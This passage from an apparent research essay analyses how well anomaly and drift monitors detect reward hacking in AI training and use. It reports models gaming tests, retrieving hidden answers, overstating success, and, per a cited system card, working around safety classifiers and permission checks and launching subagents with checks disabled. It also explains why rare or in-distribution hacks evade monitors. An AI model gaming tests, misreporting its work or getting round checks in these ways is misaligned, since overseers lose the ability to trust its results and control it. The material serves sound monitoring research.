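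F1 = (2 × p × 1) / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

If 7 of 10 policies are problematic, flagging all of them gives a score of 1.4/1.7, or 0.824. Pan and colleagues report the same number as the best score for the task, and all three detectors share it. The range detector's scores on two other tasks, 0.720 and 0.857, also equal the result of flagging everything.

This happens because the benchmark reports the highest F1 over all possible thresholds. The lowest threshold flags every policy, so no detector can score less than 2p/(1 + p). The AUROCs show that the detectors in the first row had some ability to rank policies, but their F1 scores don't reflect it. Picking the best threshold also requires the labels, which a team using the monitor would not have. Results well above this minimum are more impressive, such as 0.923 in the pandemic task, where flagging every policy would score 0.632.

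### How far a model can usefully drift

Polynomaly compares separately trained policies. Someone monitoring a training run has a harder task, because the model is supposed to move away from its starting point and the monitor has to determine the point at which further movement becomes harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured where that point falls in language models.

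Gao and colleagues used reward models as proxies. These are networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the true objective. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest.

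In both cases the true reward rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues expressed it in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the initial one:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the initial gain from optimisation and β reflects how fast further optimisation erodes it. Both depend on the proxy reward model and the data behind it. (The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.)

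The peak is where the slope is zero:

Best-of-n: α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β)

Reinforcement learning: α − β − β ln d = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1)

True reward rises with drift up to this value of d and falls beyond it. According to the formula for reinforcement learning, true reward returns to its starting level when d reaches e times its value at the peak. The KL divergence is then about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

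The drift at which true reward peaks depends on the ratio of α to β, and a drift score includes neither. Consider two invented training runs with α = 1, one with a weak proxy (β = 1/2) and the other with a better proxy (β = 1/3). True reward peaks at about 7.4 nats in the first run and 54.6 in the second. If a monitor reports a drift of 20 nats in both, the first model is past its peak and its true reward has fallen from 1.36 to 1.12, while the second has reached 2.24 and is still improving towards 2.46.

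Tracking the score over time does not solve this. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence rose almost steadily throughout reinforcement learning, both before and after true quality peaked. The proxy reward also keeps rising. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that developers normally monitor these two curves during training, and that together they do not show that true quality has begun to fall. Detecting the decline requires a separate evaluation of quality.

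A team could use such an evaluation once to locate the peak and then set a limit on drift for later runs. Results from Gao and colleagues give this some support. With the same proxy and training method, their language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the general form of the reinforcement learning law also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward.

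But the limit would not carry over to a different training method, since reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation. Gao and colleagues call KL "an inadequate metric" of optimisation for this reason. They add that some changes increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially with little drift.

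The limit on drift also depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. K should therefore grow with ln M. If it grows more slowly, the team misses some of the possible gain, and if it grows faster, the team risks over-optimisation. The paper's datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a difference of about 6.2 in ln M. A drift that is excessive for a proxy trained on the smallest set could be acceptable for one trained on the largest.

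Aouad and colleagues confirmed that the best achievable reward grows with the amount of data as predicted. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model, using preferences from another AI model, so the result still needs testing in full training runs with human preferences.

Some developers have stopped trying to limit drift. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training models to reason at length, omits the usual KL penalty on the grounds that such models can diverge significantly from their starting point and the restriction is unnecessary. *Magistral* (2025) also removes the penalty, observing that the model "diverges substantially regardless" and that keeping a reference copy requires too much computation. A drift alarm on these runs would go off during the learning that the developers wanted.

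### Is this worse than unstable traffic?

The lack of a stable baseline is a worse problem for monitoring a model in training than it was for detecting network attacks. Most variation in network traffic has nothing to do with attackers, and some of it follows daily and weekly patterns that a detector can learn. In training, the same reward drives both learning and gaming. Both can appear as sustained movement away from the model's starting point, possibly at the same time, so more measurements of that distance will not separate them.

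Updating the baseline helps only partly. A team could compare each checkpoint with the previous one, so that old, legitimate changes no longer count towards the score. This might catch a sudden change like those in *Countdown-Code*. But a hack that spread slowly would enter the baseline a little at a time, just as attacks could enter a network profile that retrained itself on recent traffic.

Monitoring is easier once training has finished, because the model's weights no longer change and its behaviour varies mainly with the tasks and information it receives. Developers can also run the model again on the same inputs, which they can't do with a day of live traffic. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses this stability to build a profile of an AI agent's normal work from recurring sequences of steps. It then flags runs that break the usual order or do not make sense as a whole.

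Their system is meant to catch outside attacks, such as malicious instructions or tampered tools. It would be less suitable for catching a hack the agent learned in training, because the profile would be built from behaviour that already includes the hack. A frozen model makes drift easier to interpret, but choosing the baseline then becomes the problem.

### The case for a trusted policy

A defender of drift monitoring could answer that a trusted policy is a much better reference than raw traffic. People have verified the policy, so the baseline should contain no attacks, and a monitor can compute what the policy would do in any situation. Distance from the policy should also be informative. Laidlaw and colleagues note that human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the parked car should stand out. In their experiments, policies that hacked their reward usually did so by reaching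 states and actions that were very unlikely under the trusted policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a guarantee. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r across the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. With gains over the trusted policy measured in standard deviations, they prove that:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

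The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the trusted policy's. It penalises behaviour that is rare under the trusted policy much more heavily than the KL divergence does. For example, if the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r of 0.8 under the trusted policy, and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation, then a χ² of 1 means the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so the true reward may have risen or fallen.

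Distance and the proxy reward together can therefore help a team certify an improvement, but distance can't show that a policy outside the certified region is a hack. The calculation also needs an estimate of r, which requires some knowledge of the true reward on the trusted policy's behaviour.

Polynomaly's detectors had a trusted policy but produced mixed results. One difficulty is that a policy simple enough to trust may not perform very well. The trusted policies in the benchmark had acceptable rather than maximal reward, and the one for the parked-car task was a network with a single hidden layer of four units. A policy that drives much better might differ from it as much as one that games the reward.

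Results from training give an idea of how much true reward an agent can forgo by staying close to a trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues penalised agents for moving away from the trusted policy's occupancy measure. In the traffic task, the true reward improved from −2,280 for the trusted policy to −1,150, near the −930 that an agent achieved when trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the best penalised agent improved only from −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. Some of that shortfall is due to the flawed proxy, but it suggests that the best policies lie well away from the trusted one, where a drift monitor would probably flag them.

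*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes the same tension. Keeping a policy close to a safe reference can suppress hacking, but it can also block legitimate improvement. In the paper's three simulated robot-control tasks, a policy frozen after its initial training did much worse than one trained on the true reward, so forbidding change would have blocked a large legitimate improvement.

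Their own method compares two copies of the agent rather than measuring distance. When the agent has a new experience, the method trains one copy with it and one without it, then estimates which copy would do better by the values the agent has learned so far. It rejects the experience if including it lowers the estimate. Across seven simulated tasks, this prevented hacking while the agents continued to improve, with results comparable to training on the true reward. In a variant of one task where the suspicious bonus was harmless, the method accepted every experience. The method needs some initial data without hacks so that the agent's first estimates reflect the intended goal.

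Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, address cases where no high-performing reference policy is available. They pair the behaviour of a mediocre reference policy with that of an agent trained on the proxy, collect human-style preferences between the two, and use those preferences to correct the reward. The reference policy is useful as a contrast, but the preferences determine whether a difference is good or bad.

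### Drift monitors in 2025 and 2026

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, analysed 15,247 training episodes across 15 environments. Their countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6 per cent in controlled conditions, but they expect more difficulty in practice, partly because behaviour changes and false alarms cause problems.

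*Trajectory Guard* (2026) tested two standard unsupervised detectors on the plans of language-model agents and found that they missed differences in meaning. Its own detector, a neural network designed for sequences, reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 and took 32 milliseconds per check, compared with more than half a second for a language-model judge. Those scores come from synthetic benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of whether the detector could recognise a hack that a model had learned by itself.

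A monitor can stay accurate as a model changes if it is built to detect a specified behavior. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor on the internal activations of a coding model that hardly ever hacked. They then applied it, unchanged, to a version of the model that had learned to cheat on its tests over 360 steps of reinforcement learning. At the token level, the monitor separated hacking passages from the rest with an AUROC of 0.995. On 553 complete responses, it caught every hack and raised 14 false alarms. In ten of those false alarms, a language-model judge had also marked reasoning related to hacking.

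This is a supervised monitor. Another language model wrote examples of using an exploit, considering one but rejecting it, and solving the problem honestly, and the monitor learned to tell them apart. It scores how closely the activity of the model being trained resembles a described kind of cheating, so ordinary learning doesn't necessarily trigger it, however much that model has changed. But someone had to anticipate that kind of cheating before training began.

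## How often do models game their goals, and what does that do to false alarms?

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor raised 14 false alarms on 553 responses. That would hardly matter if half of the responses were hacks, but if only ten were, most of the alarms would be false, even though the monitor would be just as accurate. The share of false alarms therefore depends on how often models hack, and published rates range from under 0.01 per cent to 95 per cent.

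### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Among N episodes, bN are hacks, and the monitor flags btN of them. The other (1 − b)N episodes are legitimate, and it flags (1 − b)fN of those. Precision is the number of real alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

Precision = bt / [bt + (1 − b)f]

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. Dividing the real alarms by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

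Real alarms / false alarms = [b / (1 − b)] × [t / f]

A flag from a monitor multiplies the odds that an episode is a hack by the ratio of the monitor's true positive rate to its false positive rate. If those rates are 80 per cent and 5 per cent, a flag multiplies the odds by 16, whatever they were before.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of having it, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is.

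Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, which writes 1,000,000 audit records a day. It suffers two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records. The base rate per record is therefore:

b = (2 × 10) / 1,000,000 = 0.00002

Suppose the detector misses nothing (t = 1) and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000 (f = 0.00001). Then:

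Precision = 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

Even with a detector this good, a third of the alarms are false. If it catches 70 per cent of intrusions instead of all of them, precision drops only to 58 per cent. But if the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2 per cent, even if the detector catches every intrusion. The false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate because harmless activity is far more common than intrusions.

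Axelsson wanted at least half of the alarms to be real, and suspected that even this was too lenient. Nobody had studied how security staff respond to false alarms, but research on the control rooms of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. The anomaly detectors Axelsson could find results for had false positive rates at least ten times too high for the hypothetical installation. Those results came from a single study, and Axelsson thought nobody had proven either that such detectors could meet the standard or that they never could.

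### The same sum for a million episodes

The table applies the formula to one million episodes of an AI model at work, with a monitor that has a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

| | If 0.1% of episodes are hacks | If 30% of episodes are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| Hacks that the monitor flags | 800 | 240,000 |
| Legitimate episodes that it flags | 49,950 | 35,000 |
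| Precision | 1.6% | 87.3% |
| Hacks that it misses | 200 | 60,000 |
| Share of unflagged episodes that are hacks | 0.02% | 8.3% |

At the lower base rate, somebody would have to read about 63 alarms to find one hack. A monitor that caught every hack would barely help, since precision would rise only to 2 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarms must number no more than the 800 real ones:

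f = 800 / 999,000 ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08%

That is about one sixtieth of the original false positive rate. If the anomaly scores of honest episodes follow a bell curve and only high scores raise an alarm, the team would have to raise its threshold from about 1.64 to about 3.16 standard deviations above the mean. Any hack that scored between the two would go undetected, so the true positive rate would probably fall below 80 per cent, which would require an even lower false positive rate.

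At the higher base rate, most alarms are correct, but the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that an episode is clean, since one unflagged episode in twelve is a hack. Axelsson noted that if intrusions reached 30 per cent of activity, the installation would have "a serious problem on its hands". AI models game their goals at that rate in some settings.

### Rates in ordinary use

The lowest published rate comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of a model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, also to finish the task, it launched subordinate agents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored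 completions (single outputs from the model). The figure includes only detected cases, so it may be too low. It also counts breaches of safeguards, many of which would not be reward hacks in the strict sense.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a higher figure from August 2026. Transluce, a research organisation, examined transcripts of real coding sessions for cases where the model overstated how well a task had gone or weakened a testing or review process. Nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. Milder cases were more common, so the base rate also depends on how severe a case must be to count.

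### Benchmarks with loopholes

Rates are much higher on tests where a model can find the answer or tamper with the grading. Rogero reports that in June 2026 the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. The auditor judged that Claude had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out in 63 per cent of its successful attempts. A team that monitors only its highest-scoring episodes would face a similarly raised base rate of gaming, because those episodes include successful hacks but exclude failed honest attempts.

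*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs and speeding up code, that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. One task was to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 finished in two steps by listing the folder, finding a file of precomputed answers that the instructions had not mentioned, and copying them. Thaman added no deliberate weaknesses and intended the setup to match common practice.

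The models' hacking rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training seems to affect the rate, since DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning afterwards, hacked in 0.6 per cent of cases. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available, R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3 per cent and Sonnet 4.5's to 1.8 per cent. Across all models and tasks, restricting file access, checking intermediate steps and similar measures cut the average rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no effect on how often the models succeeded.

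The two Claude models had no recorded hacks, but the upper confidence limit on their hacking rate was 1.3 per cent, so the benchmark cannot distinguish a model that never hacks from one that hacks in 1 per cent of episodes. Thaman also used automatic rules to identify hacks. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed hacks, but this would not be surprising even if 5 per cent of unflagged runs contained one.

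METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found some of the highest rates of gaming. Rogero cites its report on February and March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the benchmark MirrorCode. In its June 2025 report, METR also recorded a rate of 80 per cent with one original prompt. The rate did not change when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and it rose to 95 per cent when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

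### Tasks built to tempt

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the honest solution by altering the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might be to write a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. Any program that passes violates the instructions, so the pass rate directly measures how often models cheat.

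GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks from SWE-bench, which involve large software projects, when researchers changed one expected result in the tests. It cheated on 54 per cent when they added a contradictory test instead. On short, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench with one changed result, it cheated on only 2.9 per cent.

Wording and procedure also had large effects. On the contradictory version of the short problems, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent. On the contradictory version of the large projects, letting it stop and ask for human help reduced the rate from 54 to 9 per cent. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5 per cent without a warning against hacking and 20 per cent with one. But prompts do not always help. On impossible tasks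 that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0 to 31.6 per cent with the warning, while Mythos Preview's fell from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent.

A team can't use these figures as the base rate in Bayes' rule for ordinary use, because most ordinary tasks are possible. If one task in a hundred had contradictory tests, a model that cheated on 76 per cent of those and on nothing else would cheat on 0.76 per cent of all tasks. To predict the base rate, a team needs to know how often situations that prompt cheating arise and how often the model cheats in them.

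The last column of the next table shows the precision the same monitor (true positive rate 80 per cent, false positive rate 5 per cent) would have at each measured rate of gaming.

| Date | Setting | Rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 in internal use, safeguard workarounds per completion | Under 0.01% | Under 0.2% |
| August 2026 | Real coding sessions, severe cases per session | About 2% | 25% |
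| June 2026 | Opus 4.8 Max, successful SWE-bench Pro solutions | 63% | 96% |
| May 2026 | 13 models, multi-step tasks with shortcuts | 6.5% | 53% |
| May 2026 | The same tasks after hardening | 0.8% | 11% |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems, no warning | 37.5% | 91% |
| February–March 2026 | Opus 4.6, early MirrorCode tasks | About 80% | 98% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5, large projects with one changed test result | 76% | 98% |
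| October 2025 | GPT-5, short problems with one changed test result | 2.9% | 32% |
| June 2025 | METR's test with its original prompt | 80% | 98% |

The rows cover different behaviours, so they do not show a trend over time. They do show that, with the same error rates, a monitor could look excellent on a benchmark built to provoke hacking and yet produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use. Precision can also fall while the monitor misses fewer hacks. Hardening the tasks lowers precision from 53 to 11 per cent, but it also reduces missed hacks from about 130 to 16 in every 10,000 episodes.

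### Actions, episodes and training runs

A base rate is meaningless without a unit. Axelsson treated every ten audit records as one event and admitted that this avoided the question of how much data a detector should see before we can say it missed an attack. For AI models, the unit could be an action, an episode, a checkpoint or a whole training run.

Suppose a model completes 10,000 episodes of 50 actions each, and 100 of the episodes contain a single hacking action. The base rate is 0.02 per cent of actions but 1 per cent of episodes. If the episodes come from ten checkpoints and each checkpoint produced at least one hack, the base rate is 100 per cent of checkpoints. The choice of unit may explain part of the difference between the two figures from ordinary use. If each coding session involved 200 completions, and 2 per cent of sessions contained one bad completion, the rate per completion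 would be 0.01 per cent.

A larger unit raises the base rate, but it can also raise the false positive rate. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 50-action episode is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9 per cent. With a true positive rate of 80 per cent, precision in this example is about 14 per cent whether the team counts actions or episodes. The larger unit helps only if the monitor uses information that single actions lack, such as how they fit together. OpenAI adopted monitoring of whole trajectories after incidents with a long-running model that could work around an approval system. This monitoring is meant to answer the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

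Longer tasks may also change how a model behaves. Thaman linked tasks into chains and found that hacking rose moderately up to a length of four, then sharply at five. If each step carried the same small risk, the total would rise smoothly. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step because it is the first that the model cannot check for itself, as the grader uses hidden data.

### Pooling the alarms

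A team that wants to know whether a model has started to hack can count alarms over many episodes and check whether there are more than usual, without having to identify each hack.

Take 10,000 episodes and the same monitor. If none of the episodes are hacks, the expected number of alarms is 10,000 × 0.05 = 500. The standard deviation is:

√(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 21.8

If 1 per cent of the episodes are hacks, the monitor flags 80 of the 100 hacks and, on average, 495 of the 9,900 legitimate episodes. The expected total of 575 is 75 above normal, or about 3.4 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess this large only about three times in 10,000. The team would have good evidence of a change even though just 14 per cent of the alarms flag actual hacks.

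If only 0.1 per cent of the episodes are hacks, the expected total is 507.5. That is a third of a standard deviation above normal, and nobody would notice it. In general, the excess in standard deviations is:

z = b(t − f) × √N / √(f(1 − f))

Because z grows with the square root of N, a base rate one tenth as high requires 100 times as many episodes. The team would need a million episodes to detect hacks at 0.1 per cent as clearly as it detects them at 1 per cent with 10,000 episodes.

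This calculation assumes alarms are independent. Developers often have a model attempt the same task several times, and an odd but harmless task could set off the monitor on every attempt. In the extreme case where either every episode in a group of ten raises a false alarm or none does, the standard deviation grows to about 69. The excess of 75 alarms is then only 1.1 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

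The calculation also assumes that the team knows the false positive rate and that the rate stays constant. If the team estimated it from 10,000 earlier episodes, the error in that estimate reduces the excess from 3.4 to 2.4 standard deviations. More seriously, ordinary learning could easily raise the false positive rate from 5 to 5.75 per cent, which would also produce 575 alarms without any hacks. If hacks occurred in only 0.1 per cent of episodes, a rise to 5.075 per cent would produce the same excess as the hacks, and collecting a million episodes would not show which was the cause. Pooling can therefore work well for a finished model on a steady mix of tasks, but it is much less reliable during training.

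### When hacks are common

High base rates of hacking solve the problem of precision, but they also put many hacks in any baseline built from the model's own episodes. Suppose a team sets the threshold so that 5 per cent of the baseline would raise an alarm. If 30 per cent of episodes are hacks, both in the baseline and afterwards, the monitor can catch at most 5/30, or one hack in six, even if it scores every hack above every legitimate episode. At 80 per cent, it can catch at most one in sixteen. In this best case all its alarms would be real, so the monitor would look excellent to anyone who checked only precision. In practice it would probably do worse, since behaviour that makes up much of the baseline may not look unusual.

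A single training run can have both problems. In *Countdown-Code*, the hacking rates of two models rose from near zero to at least 80 per cent. Early in such a run, most alarms would be false. Later, any baseline refreshed with recent episodes would consist largely of hacks. A baseline from a hardened version of the environment could help because hacks would be rarer in it, but the hardening might change how an honest model works.

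### What an alarm costs

Someone on a security team has to examine each alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. False alarms also make people less attentive to real ones. Axelsson repeats the old advice that an intruder should try to get past a burglar alarm during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and less likely to react.

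In the earlier example of a million episodes, 0.1 per cent of them hacks, the monitor raises 50,750 alarms. Reviewing them at ten minutes each (an invented figure) would take about 8,460 hours. That is more than four people work in a year, and over ten hours for each hack found. If 30 per cent of the episodes were hacks, review would take under 12 minutes per hack found.

An AI developer can have another model read the alarms before people do. *Trajectory Guard* timed a language-model judge at just over half a second per check. At half a second each, the 50,750 alarms would take about seven hours of computing. Long transcripts would take longer, but the judge would still be far faster than human reviewers.

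The judge also makes mistakes. Zhong and colleagues found that language-model monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on their short programming problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on large software projects. Suppose a judge recognises 65 per cent of the real hacks that reach it and keeps 2 per cent of the false alarms. It then passes 520 hacks and 999 false alarms to human reviewers, who have about 250 hours of reading instead of 8,460. Precision rises from 1.6 to 34 per cent, but the two stages together miss 480 of the 1,000 hacks.

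Review is cheap enough that the developer could skip the anomaly detector and have the judge read all million episodes. At the same error rates, the judge would find 650 hacks instead of 520, but it would also raise 19,980 false alarms. The anomaly detector is therefore still useful as a filter, provided that its errors are unrelated to the judge's. They may well be related, because both could flag an honest but unusual solution or miss a hack that resembles ordinary work.

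## Can a hack look like normal behaviour?

An anomaly detector can catch a hack only if the hack leaves an unusual trace in whatever the detector records. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the data behind its reward, where the reward is least reliable. A hack found this way would probably be rare in the trusted baseline too, which gives some reason to expect an unusual trace.

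An in-distribution hack looks normal because its observable features are common in the baseline. The baseline may already contain the hack, or the hack may consist of ordinary actions that are improper only in context. A hack can also look strange but happen so rarely that it barely changes the model's average behaviour.

### Hacks already in the baseline

The models in *Countdown-Code* had to combine given numbers to reach a target. They could edit both the file with their answer and the file that tested it. To prepare the models for reinforcement learning, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini produce about 16,000 worked examples. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it occasionally cheated, for instance by rewriting the test so that it always passed. The researchers followed common practice and kept every example that passed. This left 15,599 examples, of which about 1.2 per cent were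 hacks. Filtering by test result can't remove successful hacks, because they pass by definition.

The fine-tuned models hardly hacked until reinforcement learning began, so a team that tested one before then might well have accepted it as a trusted baseline. When the most susceptible model hacked, it nearly always disabled the check in the test file. A smaller model that had learned to hack without the examples changed the target number. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero.

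If hacks of this kind make up 1.2 per cent of the baseline, a detector that flags 5 per cent of the baseline could in principle still catch all of them. But a detector strict enough for rare hacks, flagging only 0.1 per cent of the baseline, can catch at most one in twelve.

Models can hack even if nobody has fine-tuned them on hacks. When two such models were tested on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, a language-model judge found that 3 to 4 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests contained hacks, such as expected answers copied into the code.

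A model can also learn a habit from the baseline that becomes a hack only under further training. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge scored answers to science questions against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. One model first learned from answers a teacher had written to satisfy the rubric. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly wrote that its answers met the rubric when they lacked the required content. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2 per cent of its responses, compared with 1.7 per cent for a model prepared by a different method. When the judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions to give no credit for such claims, the first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's score barely changed.

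Cleaning the baseline worked in *Countdown-Code* because answers can be checked with simple arithmetic. Most tasks have no such check, so someone has to recognise the hacks to remove them, which unsupervised detection was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Ordinary actions in the wrong context

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a task in which an AI agent had to identify telecom records that referred to the same entity. One agent built a program that matched the records it had been given. The other found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Both submitted acceptable files and received the full reward of 1.00.

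Agents routinely download files and reformat tables. A detector that recorded web addresses might flag an unfamiliar one, but honest agents also visit new sites to find documentation or software. The download was a hack because of what the files contained and what the task was meant to test. Reading a project's edit history to copy the official fix is a hack for the same reasons.

Zheng and colleagues tried to supply some of the missing context with a system that records how files, permissions and results move through the test infrastructure, and compares this with a description of what each task allows. It was 96 per cent accurate at distinguishing runs that used a loophole from runs that only had one available, compared with 36 per cent for a detector that had only the transcript. This method is closer to checking rules than to learning what is normal. In the telecom case, however, every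 recorded transfer was permissible, and an auditor still had to judge what the downloaded files were.

Language-model judges also have trouble with context. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested them on 517 coding sessions, 268 of which contained hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions and software engineers checked them. Judges were fairly good at naming mechanical hacks such as edited tests, with F1 scores of about 0.6 to 0.95. Their scores fell to between 0 and 0.4 for hacks that depended on intent or context, such as exploiting leaked information, while people did well on both kinds.

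Judges detected hacks better when they could compare sessions. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 0.45 when it received one session at a time and 0.63 when it received several together. Judges also did better when more of the sessions in a group were honest. This supports using a baseline, but these judges had a definition of reward hacking, which an anomaly detector lacks.

### Rare hacks and average drift

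A model that hacks only occasionally can stay close to its baseline on average, even if each hack is extremely unusual. Let Q be the baseline's distribution over episodes and H the distribution of a policy that always hacks. Suppose a model hacks with probability ε and otherwise follows the baseline. Its distribution is:

P = (1 − ε)Q + εH

Write r(x) for the ratio H(x)/Q(x), and let f(u) = u ln u. Then P(x)/Q(x) = 1 − ε + εr(x), and the KL divergence becomes:

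KL(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) f(1 − ε + εr(x))

The second derivative of f is 1/u, which is positive, so f is convex. Its value at a weighted average of two points is therefore no greater than the weighted average of its values at those points. Taking the points 1 and r(x), and using f(1) = 0:

f((1 − ε) × 1 + ε × r(x)) ≤ (1 − ε)f(1) + εf(r(x)) = εf(r(x))

Multiplying by Q(x) and summing over all episodes gives the mixture bound:

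KL(P‖Q) ≤ ε Σ Q(x) r(x) ln r(x) = ε × KL(H‖Q)

Suppose the baseline would produce a hack once in about 485 million episodes. A model that always used the hack would drift ln(485 million), or 20 nats, from the baseline, but one that used it in 1 per cent of episodes would drift only about 0.14 nats. Useful training can easily move a model by several nats, since true reward often keeps rising well beyond that point. An alarm on average drift set high enough to allow useful training would therefore not respond to a drift of 0.14 nats.

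Scoring each episode separately could still reveal the hack. A monitor with access to both models can calculate ln[P(x)/Q(x)], which measures how much more likely the current model is to produce an episode than the baseline is. In this example, an honest episode scores −0.01 and a hack scores 15.4, so a threshold of 10 would separate them. KL divergence hides the difference because it averages these scores over the model's episodes, 99 per cent of which are honest.

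The separation is perfect only because the model has not changed in any other way. If ordinary learning had raised the scores of many honest episodes to around 20, a score of 15.4 would not stand out. Contamination of the baseline would also weaken the signal. If the baseline already produced the hack in 1.2 per cent of episodes, a hack would score 0.6.

Grouping similar behaviours does not reliably reveal rare misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues caution that misbehaviour in very few runs may not form a visible cluster in their tool's display.

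### Catastrophic Goodhart

Rare hacking usually raises the average reward only slightly. If a task is scored as pass or fail, hacking in 1 per cent of episodes can raise the average score by at most 0.01. Rare hacks can raise the average substantially only if the proxy reward sometimes takes enormous values.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this is possible. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result depends on whether the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the baseline. A reward X is heavy-tailed if, for every s > 0:

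e^(sx) × Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

Kwa and colleagues consider reward distributions in which the probability of a very high reward falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that for any such distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. They extend the proof to policies that produce text one token at a time, as language models do.

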